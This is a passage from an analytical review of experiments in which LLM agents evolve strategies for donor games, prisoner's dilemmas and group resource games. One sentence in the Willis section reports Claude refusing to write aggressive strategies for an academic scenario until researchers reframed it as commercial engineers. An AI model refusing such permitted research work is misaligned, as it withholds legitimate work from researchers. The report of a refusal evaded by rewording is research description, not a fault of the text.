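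The second is that Claude's strategies are better at punishing free riders, so that generous agents are more likely to survive. Vallinder and Hughes checked this by comparing the donations of survivors with those of agents about to leave, using each model's best run. Survivors donated more in six generations of the Claude run and in two of the GPT-4o run. The effect is "quite weak", as they say, since a fair coin tossed ten times comes up heads at least six times in 38% of cases. Because they chose the best run, the Claude population may also favour generous agents more than a typical one would.

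The third explanation is mutation bias, since Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors and GPT-4o's were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes say a proper test would compare the newcomers' strategies against a fixed background population, but they did not run one. Pilgrim and colleagues added a neutral condition to their experiment partly for this reason. The AAMAS paper presents the first two explanations as findings and no longer mentions the third, although the published data support it at least as well as the second.

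Some informal trials also suggest that the model's own tendencies matter. Vallinder said in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution that GPT-4o agents cooperated when their prompt told them to, but that merely reminding them that cooperation would bring cooperation in return had surprisingly little effect. Giving every agent the same cooperative personality had a strong effect. However, GPT-4o's cooperation did not grow from one generation to the next in any of these trials.

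Vallinder also mixed the models, starting with four agents of each kind and adding two of each per generation. This population did only slightly better than GPT-4o alone and declined slowly. He thought the GPT-4o agents at first exploited the more cooperative ones, which then adjusted their strategies. He expected that one or two GPT-4o agents would do badly in an established Claude population, but had not tested this.

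### Newer models and gossip

All three models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full experiment with newer models. Hughes invited others to try, and CakeCrusher's public re-implementation on GitHub includes charts from one run, but the project is unfinished and its description does not name the model. Cost is hardly the obstacle, since one run in 2024 cost $10.21 with Claude, $6.90 with GPT-4o and $0.09 with Gemini. Until someone repeats the experiment, the ranking of the three models is weak evidence about their successors.

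*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the closest newer work, examines how reputation spreads within a single game, without generations or selection. In Vallinder and Hughes's design, a program keeps accurate records and shows them to every donor. In the newer study, only the donor and the recipient know what happened. The recipient then writes a public message about the donor in one of five tones, and other agents have to decide whether to believe it.

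A donor in this game chooses whether to give at a fixed cost *c*. If it gives, it can receive *b* in the next round, when it is the recipient. If *γ* is the value of a point in the next round relative to a point now, giving is worthwhile when *γb* ≥ *c*, provided that others reward givers and refuse the rest. Zhu and colleagues prove that this condition allows a stable cooperative outcome when the game has no end and recipients gossip truthfully. Universal defection is also stable, so gossip makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

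They tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, five times each. The table gives the share of donors that cooperated in the game without an announced end.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
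| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |

Zhu and colleagues class the last four as reasoning models. None of these cooperated without gossip, when they had nothing to gain from cooperating. Even with gossip, they mostly defected when they knew which round would be the last, while some of the other models kept cooperating. They cooperated less when they valued future points less. The reasoning models were also more likely to criticise defectors openly, while the others mainly made neutral comments.

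Agents seem to cooperate more when they can communicate in words. When they could send only a 0 or a 1, cooperation dropped sharply unless they had been told which digit meant approval. Even then, several models cooperated less than with free text, perhaps because a sentence can explain what the donor did wrong.

Zhu and colleagues criticise Vallinder and Hughes for relying on central records and for using a finite game in which cooperation is not an equilibrium. The first criticism is fair, but the second is less convincing. Zhu and colleagues' proof that everyone defects in a finite game assumes that the agents know how many rounds there are, and Vallinder and Hughes withheld that number.

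Gossip also allows agents to lie. In one test, Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused the others. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the two liars, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and stopped giving to agents that kept defecting. If the half that earned the most had survived and passed on their strategies, lying would probably have become less common with those models. With the other models, new agents might have learned to lie from the survivors.

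## Cooperation between repeated partners: the prisoner's dilemma

When two agents play many rounds together, each can respond to what its partner has done so far, returning a favour or retaliating for an injury in the next round. Biologists call this direct reciprocity. The agents do not need gossip or public records because each sees firsthand how the other behaves.

### Tit for tat over five rounds

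Suppose that agent Y, which plays tit for tat, meets a partner that shares in every round except the third.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Y** | shares | shares | shares | keeps | shares |
| **Partner** | shares | shares | keeps | shares | shares |
| **Points for Y** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| **Points for partner** | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

By keeping in round 3, the partner gets 5 points instead of 3. In round 4 it gets 0 instead of 3, because Y copies the partner's last move. If another round follows with probability *w*, the defection changes the partner's expected total by

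2 − 3*w*

points, so it is a mistake when *w* is above two thirds. Constant defection against tit for tat is already a mistake when *w* is above one half. At a *w* of 0.6, then, a partner should not defect all the time but can gain by defecting now and then.

Both agents have 14 points after the five rounds. Tit for tat never finishes a match ahead of its partner. It can do well in a population only because both players tend to score a lot of points in its matches.

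### Aggression in a population of twelve

Willis and colleagues tested how direct reciprocity fares under selection, using programs based on strategies that ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written for aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes. In each 1,000-round match, an agent played one of the 25 programs for its attitude. They ran the Moran process 100 times for each setting, each time until all 12 agents had the same attitude. Some runs started with four agents of each attitude, and others with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents. They tested both starting populations with and without noise that reversed 10% of moves.

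Willis and colleagues also varied how they asked for a strategy. The basic prompt described the game openly. In the self-critique version, the model then listed faults in its strategy and rewrote it. A third version presented a situation such as a trade negotiation, without any game theory, and afterwards asked the model to adapt its plan to the game. One of these scenarios was originally about academics who could share or hide their findings, and Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it. The refusals stopped when the researchers changed the academics to commercial engineers.

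Most cooperative and neutral strategies began by cooperating and then roughly followed tit for tat, while aggressive ones typically began by defecting. With ChatGPT-4o, the basic prompt and no noise, the agent on the left earned these average points per round:

| | Aggressive partner | Cooperative partner | Neutral partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive agent** | 1.81 | 2.09 | 2.26 |
| **Cooperative agent** | 1.55 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
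| **Neutral agent** | 1.55 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

An aggressive agent outscores a cooperative partner by 2.09 to 1.55. But two cooperative agents earn 3.00 each, so aggression is a poor choice when most partners are cooperative. It is the best choice available when most partners are aggressive, because an aggressive agent earns 1.81 against an aggressive partner, while a cooperative agent earns 1.55.

Each type's average payoff therefore depends on the number of aggressive agents. In the next table, half of the remaining agents are cooperative and half are neutral.

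| Aggressive agents out of 12 | Points per round, aggressive | Points per round, others |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.73 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 6 | 2.01 | 2.21 |
| 8 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 1.88 | 1.68 |

When four agents (33% of the population) started out aggressive, they earned clearly less than the others, and aggression took over in 14% of runs. When eight started out aggressive, agents of all three attitudes earned the same. Aggression took over in 66% of those runs, almost exactly its starting share of 67%, so selection gave it no advantage on balance.

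Willis and colleagues call ChatGPT-4o's aggressive attitude evolutionarily stable, which means that a few agents of another type should not be able to invade. This stability gives only weak protection in a population of twelve. With these payoffs, the general formula for the Moran process gives a single non-aggressive agent among eleven aggressive ones an 8.0% chance of taking over, slightly below the 8.3% it would have by luck alone. Non-aggressive agents do badly at first, but they earn more than aggressive ones if chance brings their number above four. A single aggressive agent among eleven non-aggressive ones has only a 3.4% chance of taking over.

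Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive strategies did worse. They earned only 1.42 points against cooperative partners because they defected so often that the partners defected too. The aggressive strategies took over in 4% of runs from the balanced start and 36% from the aggressive start.

### Four newer models

In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the protocol with newer models and 500 runs per setting. The table gives the percentage of runs in which an attitude took over. Every attitude starts with 33% of the balanced population, and aggression starts with 67% of the aggressive one.

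| Model and prompt | Balanced: aggressive / cooperative / neutral | Balanced with noise: aggressive | Aggressive start: aggressive | Aggressive start with noise: aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, basic | 2 / 49 / 49 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, scenario | 5 / 48 / 47 | 28 | 32 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, self-critique | 23 / 39 / 38 | 29 | 59 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, basic | 2 / 49 / 48 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
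| Gemini 2.5 Flash, scenario | 24 / 47 / 30 | 40 | 65 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, self-critique | 21 / 47 / 32 | 36 | 56 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, basic | 14 / 42 / 45 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, scenario | 19 / 43 / 38 | 36 | 60 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, self-critique | 27 / 40 / 33 | 32 | 62 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, basic | 2 / 53 / 45 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, scenario | 12 / 45 / 43 | 31 | 46 | 66 |
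| GPT-5.4 Mini, self-critique | 4 / 70 / 26 | 25 | 28 | 60 |

Cooperation was the most common outcome in 10 of the 12 balanced, noiseless cases, which Zúñiga Bolívar takes as confirmation that the cooperative bias persists. But in four of those ten, cooperation led the neutral attitude by only one or two percentage points, which is within sampling error. Neutral strategies also play much like cooperative ones in most cases. Aggression finished below its starting share in all 12 cases, which is better evidence that the bias persists.

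The highest cooperative share, 70% for GPT-5.4 Mini with self-critique, is 37 points above the starting share. Only 2% of the same model's outcomes were aggressive with the basic prompt, so self-critique could do little to reduce aggression. Compared with the basic prompt, self-critique raised the cooperative share by 17 points and lowered the neutral share by 19, so cooperative strategies gained at the expense of neutral ones.

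Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 77% aggressive outcomes with the scenario prompt, noise and an aggressive start. This is only 10 points above the starting share, but over 500 runs the gap is too large to be chance. Its cooperative strategies were unusually easy to exploit. Even without noise, they earned 0.99 points against aggressive partners, who earned 1.80. In the text, Zúñiga Bolívar counts two cases in which aggression rose above its starting share from the noisy, aggressive start. The table includes a third, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 70%, but that small increase could be chance.

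Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the outcome correlates most strongly with a model's provider. However, the two Gemini models differ a good deal from each other, and since each model also coded its own strategies, differences in programming skill may have contributed.

### Why self-critique usually helps aggression

A strategy that defects nearly all the time provokes its partners to defect too. A model can easily detect this problem when it critiques the strategy, and the rewritten strategy cooperates more. With ChatGPT-4o, Willis and colleagues found that self-critique raised an aggressive agent's payoff against a cooperative partner from 2.09 to 2.57. It raised the partner's payoff more, from 1.55 to 2.53.

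Self-critique also narrowed the payoff gap between aggressive and cooperative agents in all four newer models. Zúñiga Bolívar divides the average payoff of aggressive agents against the three attitudes by that of cooperative agents. This ratio rose from 0.61 to 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 0.51 to 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.81 to 0.93 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.45 to 0.58 for GPT-5.4 Mini.

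Both studies describe the narrower gap as a danger because it makes aggression more viable, but this seems too pessimistic for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When two of its aggressive agents played each other, each earned 1.00 point per round with the basic prompt, which is the payoff for permanent mutual defection, and 2.43 after self-critique. The difference in cooperation rates between its aggressive and cooperative strategies shrank from 56 percentage points to 16. As the two attitudes became more alike, selection between them weakened and the results moved towards the starting shares. Aggression rose from 2% to 23% of outcomes in the balanced population, and from 12% to 59% in the aggressive one. These are large increases, but many of the strategies counted as aggressive were no longer very aggressive.

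The worry is better founded for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where self-critique made aggressive strategies better at exploiting others. It raised the aggressive agents' payoff against cooperative partners from 1.24 to 2.29, while the partners' own payoff rose only from 1.24 to 1.47.

### How noise helps aggression

Noise lowers tit for tat's score against itself. If two tit-for-tat agents are cooperating and an accident turns one move into a defection, they begin to take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second accident can restore cooperation or leave both defecting. Over a long match, the four combinations of moves become equally common, so the agents average 2.25 points a round. Two agents that always try to cooperate would average 2.89 when noise reverses 10% of their moves.

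Some of the models' cooperative strategies handled this badly. Willis and colleagues report that, with the basic prompt, the scores of cooperative agents playing each other fell from 3.00 points to 2.62 for ChatGPT-4o and from 2.99 to 2.07 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's agents would have scored higher by playing plain tit for tat.

Noise also makes exploitation harder to detect, which is how Willis and colleagues explain why it generally favours aggression. Without noise, a partner that defects after a run of cooperation must have done so deliberately. But when there is noise, an agent that always tries to cooperate still appears to defect in 10% of rounds, and one that deliberately defects in 5% of rounds appears to defect in 14%. A partner must observe more than 200 rounds to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence, and a strategy that forgives accidental defections will also forgive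 many deliberate ones.

The payoffs support this explanation in some cases. With ChatGPT-4o and the scenario prompt, noise raised an aggressive agent's payoff against cooperative partners from 2.29 to 2.53, while the partners' payoff hardly changed. Aggressive takeovers from the aggressive start rose from 35% to 60%. But with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the basic prompt, aggressive agents gained only 0.03 points against cooperative partners. Aggression did better mainly because cooperative agents earned so little from each other under noise.

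In the newer models, noise increased aggressive outcomes in all 12 cases where the population started out balanced. But when the population started out mostly aggressive, ChatGPT-4o with the basic prompt had fewer aggressive outcomes with noise (59%) than without it (66%), although a difference this size could be chance with 100 runs.

### Has Claude become more robust to noise?

Zúñiga Bolívar measures sensitivity to noise by how far noise reduces the share of cooperative outcomes in the balanced population. Averaged over the three prompts, the share fell by 13 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. He does not regard this apparent improvement as established.

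The standard error of a percentage near 50 is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / number of runs),

or 5 percentage points for the 100 runs of the older study and 2.2 for the 500 runs of the newer one. A fall is the difference between two such percentages, and the improvement is the difference between two falls, so the errors add up. Zúñiga Bolívar puts the standard error of the improvement at about 7.8 points, which is more than the improvement itself. A less cautious calculation, which treats the three prompts as independent repetitions, still does not make it statistically significant.

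The comparison also depends on the measure. A shift from cooperative to neutral outcomes counts as damage from noise, even though the population may play almost as before. Aggressive outcomes are more informative, and noise raised them more for the newer model, by an average of 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This difference is no better established than the other one, but it is in the opposite direction.

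More runs would not remove all the uncertainty, because every run for a given model and prompt uses the same 75 strategies, and the model might write quite different ones if asked again. An error in the first version of the study gives some idea of how much the choice of strategies can matter. Two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's sets were incomplete, with 21 and 7 strategies. When Zúñiga Bolívar had the model generate full sets, the most common outcome with self-critique changed from neutral to cooperative.

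### When a match may end after any round

A match of 1,000 rounds leaves plenty of time to punish a defection, but a match that may end after any round can leave too little. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments with matches of this second kind. The models chose every move themselves, after writing a short justification, and made 31,949 decisions in all. The prompt told them the chance that the match would end after each round, which was 10%, 25% or 75%. The chance of another round, *w*, was therefore 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25, and tit for tat can deter defection at the first two values but not at the third.

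Six of the tournaments started with 24 agents: two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten classic programs. After each of five phases, the number of agents of each type changed according to

new number = old number × (type's average score / average over all types)²,

rounded to a whole number and adjusted to keep the population size constant. The heritable unit is again a label. Two tournaments used Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the other four used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, which were newer but are also out of date by now.

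| Models | Chance of ending | Google agents in phase 5 | OpenAI agents in phase 5 | Most common type in phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10% | 2 | 2 | Win-stay, lose-shift (6) |
| Older | 25% | 2 | 2 | Tit for tat (3) |
| Newer | 10% | 2 | 3 | Bayesian program (7) |
| Newer | 25% | 2 | 2 | None; all types still had 2 |
| Newer | 75% | 16 | 0 | Gemini 2.5 Flash (16) |
| Newer, with a random player added each phase | 10% | 3 | 2 | Bayesian program and generous tit for tat (4 each) |

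Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 points and changes it after earning 0 or 1. The Bayesian program estimates which of four simple strategies its partner is playing and picks the best response. Generous tit for tat forgives one defection in ten.

When each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in only 2% of its moves and grew from 2 agents to 4, 8 and 17 before ending with 16. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% of its moves and was gone by the third phase. The eight other agents left at the end played a version of tit for tat that starts by defecting. By then, all the agents were defecting almost all the time and earning about 1 point each per round. The two models' average scores were nearly the same, 2.21 and 2.17, but GPT-4o mini's average covers only the first two phases, when there were still many cooperators to earn points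 from.

In a sample of Gemini's justifications from this tournament, only one that mentioned the time horizon accompanied a decision to cooperate, and that decision followed from an arithmetic mistake. Gemini calculated that a match with a 75% chance of ending after each round would last four rounds on average, when the correct average is 1.33, and decided that cooperation was worth building. Payne and Alloui-Cros see such mistakes as evidence that the written reasoning influences the move.

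They also call a 25% chance of ending a "sweet spot" for stability, because the populations there hardly changed. Their rounding rule probably explains much of that stability. A type with two agents gains a third agent only if its score is at least about 12% above average, and loses one only if its score is at least about 13% below. Rounding erases smaller advantages at the end of each phase, however consistent they are.

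The seventh tournament started with four agents each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian program and a random player. Each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round. Gemini and the Bayesian program finished with six agents each, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three. Claude was the most forgiving, cooperating 63% of the time after a partner had exploited it, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini. Because Claude still gained an agent, forgiveness alone cannot explain why GPT-4o mini lost one. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the smaller differences in the final counts may well be due to chance.

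GPT-4o mini's failure to respond to a short horizon fits other findings from older models. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which GPT-4 did not respond to the chance of another round, although this chance strongly affects how much people cooperate.

### Newer models in a single round

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, the older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each model played against every model, with instructions to maximise its own points. In single-round social dilemmas, all the recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

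In Tewolde and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating takes away 1 point from a player and gives the partner 2. Each player gets 1 point if neither cooperates, and each cooperative move adds 1 point to the pair's total, so the average payoff minus 1 equals the share of cooperative moves. That share was 10% when the game lasted a single round and 77% when the same partners had an 80% chance of playing another round after each one. The researchers then simulated selection among the six models, with higher-scoring models gaining a larger share of the population over 1,000 steps. Cooperation in the repeated game reached 98%.

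These results agree with the Moran studies, in which partners always had 1,000 rounds together. Defecting in a single round and cooperating in a long match both make sense for an agent trying to score points. Varying the chance of another round between 70% and 90% made little difference, but with these payoffs tit for tat deters defection whenever the chance is above 50%, so there was no reason for play to change.

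*CoopEval* calls into question one explanation of the earlier results. Willis and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on human values may have given models a preference for cooperation, and Zúñiga Bolívar suggests something similar for newer models. If that preference were strong and general, it should also appear in single rounds. Tewolde and colleagues found instead that the models mostly justified their choices, including cooperative ones, by their own payoff and strategic considerations. The comparison is not exact, because the prompts differ and *CoopEval* did not assign the models attitudes. A model told to maximise its points may also set aside a preference it would otherwise follow.

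Cooperation depended heavily on keeping the same partner. When partners changed every round and agents could see each other's past actions, 41% of moves were cooperative. Also showing agents how their partner's earlier partners had behaved, which is information that justified punishment requires, did not raise this share, which was 36%.

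## Public goods and shared resources in small and large groups

An agent that plays tit for tat can punish a selfish partner by defecting in the next round. In a larger group, the same response also hurts everyone who cooperated, because no member can withhold its contribution from the free rider alone. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* examines selection under these conditions, in groups of four and 64. Its example is many AI assistants sharing an online service with limited capacity. Each assistant serves its own user best by sending as many requests as it can, but if they all do, the service slows for everyone.

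### Three group games

The researchers used three games, each lasting 20 rounds. In every round, each player either cooperates or defects. Afterwards the players learn how many others cooperated, but not which ones.

In the public goods game, each of *n* players either keeps one unit or contributes it to a pool, which is doubled and shared equally among all players. With *c* contributors, everyone receives 2*c*/*n* units, and those who kept their own unit have one more. In a group of four, a contributor gets back 2/4 = 0.5 units from its own contribution. In a group of 64, it gets back 2/64, or about 0.03. The group gains one unit from each contribution in both cases, but the contributor's net loss rises from 0.5 to about 0.97 units.

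In the collective risk dilemma, a group can prevent a disaster if enough members contribute. Each player keeps one point or spends it on prevention, and if at least half the group contributes, every player receives 2 points. A player gains from contributing only if that contribution brings the group up to half. The player then gives up 1 point to receive 2, so contributing is worthwhile on average only if the chance of being decisive is above 50%. If the other players contribute independently with the same probability, this chance is at most about 44% in a group of four and about 10% in a group of 64.

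In the common pool resource game, players harvest a stock that grows back, such as a forest. When the stock is full, a restrained player takes 2 units and an intensive one takes 4. If everyone is restrained, they take half the stock each round and the rest grows back to full size. If everyone harvests intensively, they take the whole stock in the first round and nothing grows back. What is left after a harvest can at most triple before the next one, so the stock keeps shrinking unless more than two thirds of the players are restrained. Starting from a full stock, a single intensive harvester leaves the next round's stock 16% below full in a group of four and 0.8% below full in a group of 64.

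### What 512 users copied

In each generation, the 512 simulated users play in random groups until everyone has played at least four games. They may then copy a peer's labels for model and attitude under the Fermi rule, and each label has a 0.25% chance of changing at random. The results for each game and group size are averages over the last 100 generations of 100 simulations, each lasting 2,000 generations.

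The table shows the results in percent. Because of rounding, the shares do not always add up exactly.

| | Public goods, groups of 4 | Collective risk, groups of 4 | Common pool, groups of 4 | Public goods, groups of 64 | Collective risk, groups of 64 | Common pool, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, collective | 13 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, selfish | 24 | 31 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 38 |
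| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, collective | 17 | 4 | 43 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, selfish | 27 | 13 | 41 | 16 | 6 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, collective | 9 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, selfish | 9 | 38 | 2 | 65 | 80 | 29 |
| **All collective users** | **40** | **18** | **56** | **11** | **9** | **19** |
| **Welfare efficiency** | **65** | **57** | **91** | **4** | **23** | **15** |

Welfare efficiency is 0% when a group earns the lowest total it could and 100% when it earns the highest. In the public goods game, it equals the share of cooperative moves, so users contributed 65% of the time in groups of four and 4% in groups of 64.

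The 23% in the collective risk dilemma overstates how well the evolved populations did, because a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributes scores 24%. Such a group scores above zero because a group earns least when its contributors fall one short of the threshold and waste their points.

Random changes of label alone would keep about half the users collective, so selection worked against the collective attitude in five of the six cases. The exception is the common pool resource in groups of four, where the model seems to have mattered more than the attitude. Gemini users made up 84% of that population and were split almost evenly between the two attitudes.

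Tests without evolution support the same conclusion. Groups of four Gemini strategies managed the shared resource well with any mixture of selfish and collective attitudes. Groups of 64 Gemini strategies reached only about half the possible welfare, even when all of them were collective. In the public goods game, all-selfish Gemini groups still did fairly well, but all-selfish GPT groups earned close to the minimum.

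### Why small groups can favour cooperation

Randomly formed groups of four are far more likely than groups of 64 to consist entirely of collective users, but a selfish user is as likely as a collective one to be placed with three collective partners. If collective users contributed unconditionally, a selfish user would earn 0.5 points more per round than a collective user with the same partners. Collective users can therefore gain an advantage only if their partners respond to what they do.

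Suppose collective users contribute in the first round, and in later rounds only if all the other members contributed in the previous one. Selfish users never contribute. A collective user with three collective partners earns 2 points in each of the 20 rounds, for a total of 40. A selfish user with the same partners earns 2.5 points in the first round but only 1 point in each of the other 19, for a total of 21.5, because the partners stop contributing. If any partner is selfish, cooperation stops after the first round whatever the user does, and a collective user earns 0.5 points less in total than a selfish user would with the same partners.

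If *p* is the share of collective users in a large population, the chance of having three collective partners is *p*³. The average advantage of being collective is then

18.5*p*³ − 0.5(1 − *p*³) = 19*p*³ − 0.5,

which is positive when *p* is above 30%. In a group of 64, the same calculation gives

19*p*⁶³ − 0.97,

which is positive only when *p* is above 95%. Collective users can therefore spread from a fairly small minority in groups of four, but in groups of 64 they need to be almost the whole population already.

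The models' collective strategies for the public goods game were often more tolerant than this. Gemini's came closest to requiring that all three partners had contributed, while Claude's and GPT's were closer to requiring only one. Tolerance helps sustain cooperation in a mixed group, but it also rewards free riders. If three tolerant partners contribute in every round, a selfish user earns 2.5 points a round, or 50 in total, compared with 40 for contributing. A strategy for a large group almost has to be somewhat tolerant, since 64 players will rarely all cooperate.

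The collective risk dilemma is different because a wholly collective group has no advantage. Each of the four members gets 2 points if all contribute, but if only two do, those two still get 2 points each and the others get 3. The most successful groups are therefore half contributors and half free riders. In the tests against every possible history, collective strategies contributed in 70% to 91% of cases, depending on the model, which is more than the group needs. A selfish user can easily profit from such partners without causing the disaster. Groups of four still reached 57% of the possible welfare with only 18% collective users, partly because selfish strategies also contribute in some circumstances.

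The public goods results do not isolate the effect of group size, because the multiplier stayed at 2 and a contributor's own return therefore fell as the group grew. With a multiplier of 32, a player in a group of 64 would get back half its contribution, as in a group of four. Without a test at that multiplier, it is unclear how much of the fall from 65% to 4% comes from the smaller return and how much from the difficulty of coordinating 64 players.

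### Stronger and weaker selection

The researchers repeated the simulations with selection four times weaker and four times stronger. Each cell in the table gives the share of collective users, followed by welfare efficiency, both in percent.

| Game and group size | *β* = 0.25 | *β* = 1 | *β* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 53 / 71 | 40 / 65 | 18 / 49 |
| Collective risk, 4 | 26 / 67 | 18 / 57 | 24 / 56 |
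| Common pool, 4 | 61 / 83 | 56 / 91 | 12 / 94 |
| Public goods, 64 | 23 / 19 | 11 / 4 | 4 / 1 |
| Collective risk, 64 | 24 / 26 | 9 / 23 | 3 / 24 |
| Common pool, 64 | 36 / 24 | 19 / 15 | 6 / 8 |

Large groups did badly at every selection strength. The finding that small groups sustain cooperation is less robust, at least in the public goods game, where their collective share fell to 18% under the strongest selection. This suggests that users would abandon the collective attitude more often if they were better at recognising which setup earns more.

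In groups of four that shared a resource, stronger selection reduced the proportion of users with collective strategies to 12% but raised welfare to 94%. By then, 87% of users had selfish Gemini strategies, which managed the resource well in small groups. The attitude users ask for is therefore a poor predictor of how well a group will do.

### Larger populations can have the opposite effect

The 512-user simulations vary the number of agents that play together and keep the number that compete constant. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) instead always had six agents play together and calculated how selection would work in populations of different sizes.

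In one version of the collective risk dilemma, each of six players starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 units in total, all six players lose their remaining units with a known probability. Because they share the same target and risk, a player who contributes less than another always expects to keep more, unless missing the target means certain loss.

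When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which typically contributed 2 units for nine rounds and then nothing. With a 90% risk of disaster, groups chosen by selection reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups chosen at random. In a population of 30 with a risk of 50% or 90%, selection instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed its fair share of 2 units in nearly every round. The shift to Gemini already occurred in populations of seven or eight agents.

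The likely reason is that in a population of six, an agent that makes its own group fail harms its closest competitors, while in a larger population it also falls behind members of other groups that succeeded. The result did not hold under weak selection. It also did not hold when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the five models from the comparison, so it may not extend to other sets of models.

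Population size can matter even when agents have no conflict of interest. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) rewarded pairs of agents for choosing the same word. Above a certain population size, which varied by model and by pair of words, populations that reached agreement always settled on the same word.

Neither the 512-user simulations nor Huynh and colleagues' calculations let successful groups replace unsuccessful ones. Luis Celiktemel and others tested such replacement in *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (2026). According to Huynh and colleagues, prompts in that study collapsed into defection when selection acted on individuals but remained prosocial when it acted on groups.

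### Ten villagers who vote on a rule

The simulated users can copy a successful peer but cannot agree on a rule. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2026), Gupta, Zhong and colleagues let agents in a fishing village agree on rules. Ten agents share a lake that holds up to 300 units of fish. Each chooses a fishing effort between 0 and 1, and its catch is proportional to its effort and the remaining stock. Every agent must eat a fixed amount each round, so fishing too little is also dangerous. A run ends when the fish run out, an agent starves, or 50 rounds have passed.

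The agents do not know the formulas for the catch or the growth of the stock. Each agent starts with a short personal strategy, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". After fishing, the agents see each other's effort and total payoff, and each can fine one villager. They then rewrite their personal strategies, propose a policy for the community and vote on the proposals. The winning policy goes into every agent's prompt for the next round.

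Gupta and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, with ten runs per condition. When the fish stock regrew quickly, DeepSeek-R1 populations survived significantly longer than all others and often reached round 50, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 populations usually lasted about 30 rounds. The choice of model explained 28% of the variation in survival time, and the mix of altruistic and selfish starting strategies explained 2%. Populations of smaller models often lasted longer if they started out selfish, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too few fish to feed themselves.

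When fish regrew slowly, populations of the larger models survived longer with altruistic starting strategies. Smaller models overfished early whatever they started with.

The paper's 2025 preprint includes examples of policies that two populations proposed in the rich environment. DeepSeek-R1 first proposed that everyone fish at full effort. By round 10 it proposed an effort of 0.6, and by round 50 a strict range of 0.60 to 0.65, with penalties and support for two villagers in trouble. Gupta and colleagues describe GPT-4o's targets as essentially unchanged, but the printed examples fall from 1.0 to 0.6 over the first 30 rounds. GPT-4o seems to have reached a similar level more slowly and then stayed there.

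To separate the effects of voting and of learning from peers, they removed one or both for three of the models.

| What agents could use | Average survival in rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Peers' results only | 17.6 |
| Voting only | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23 |

The paper does not report the last figure, but it follows from the overall average of 21.0 if each condition had the same number of runs. Seeing which peers did well helped very little by itself, and it may even have made voting less effective. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents imitate whoever is doing best in the short term, and that can be someone who is overfishing. With voting only, populations that started out selfish survived 38.2 rounds on average. The benefit of voting also depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o averaged only 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other two models.

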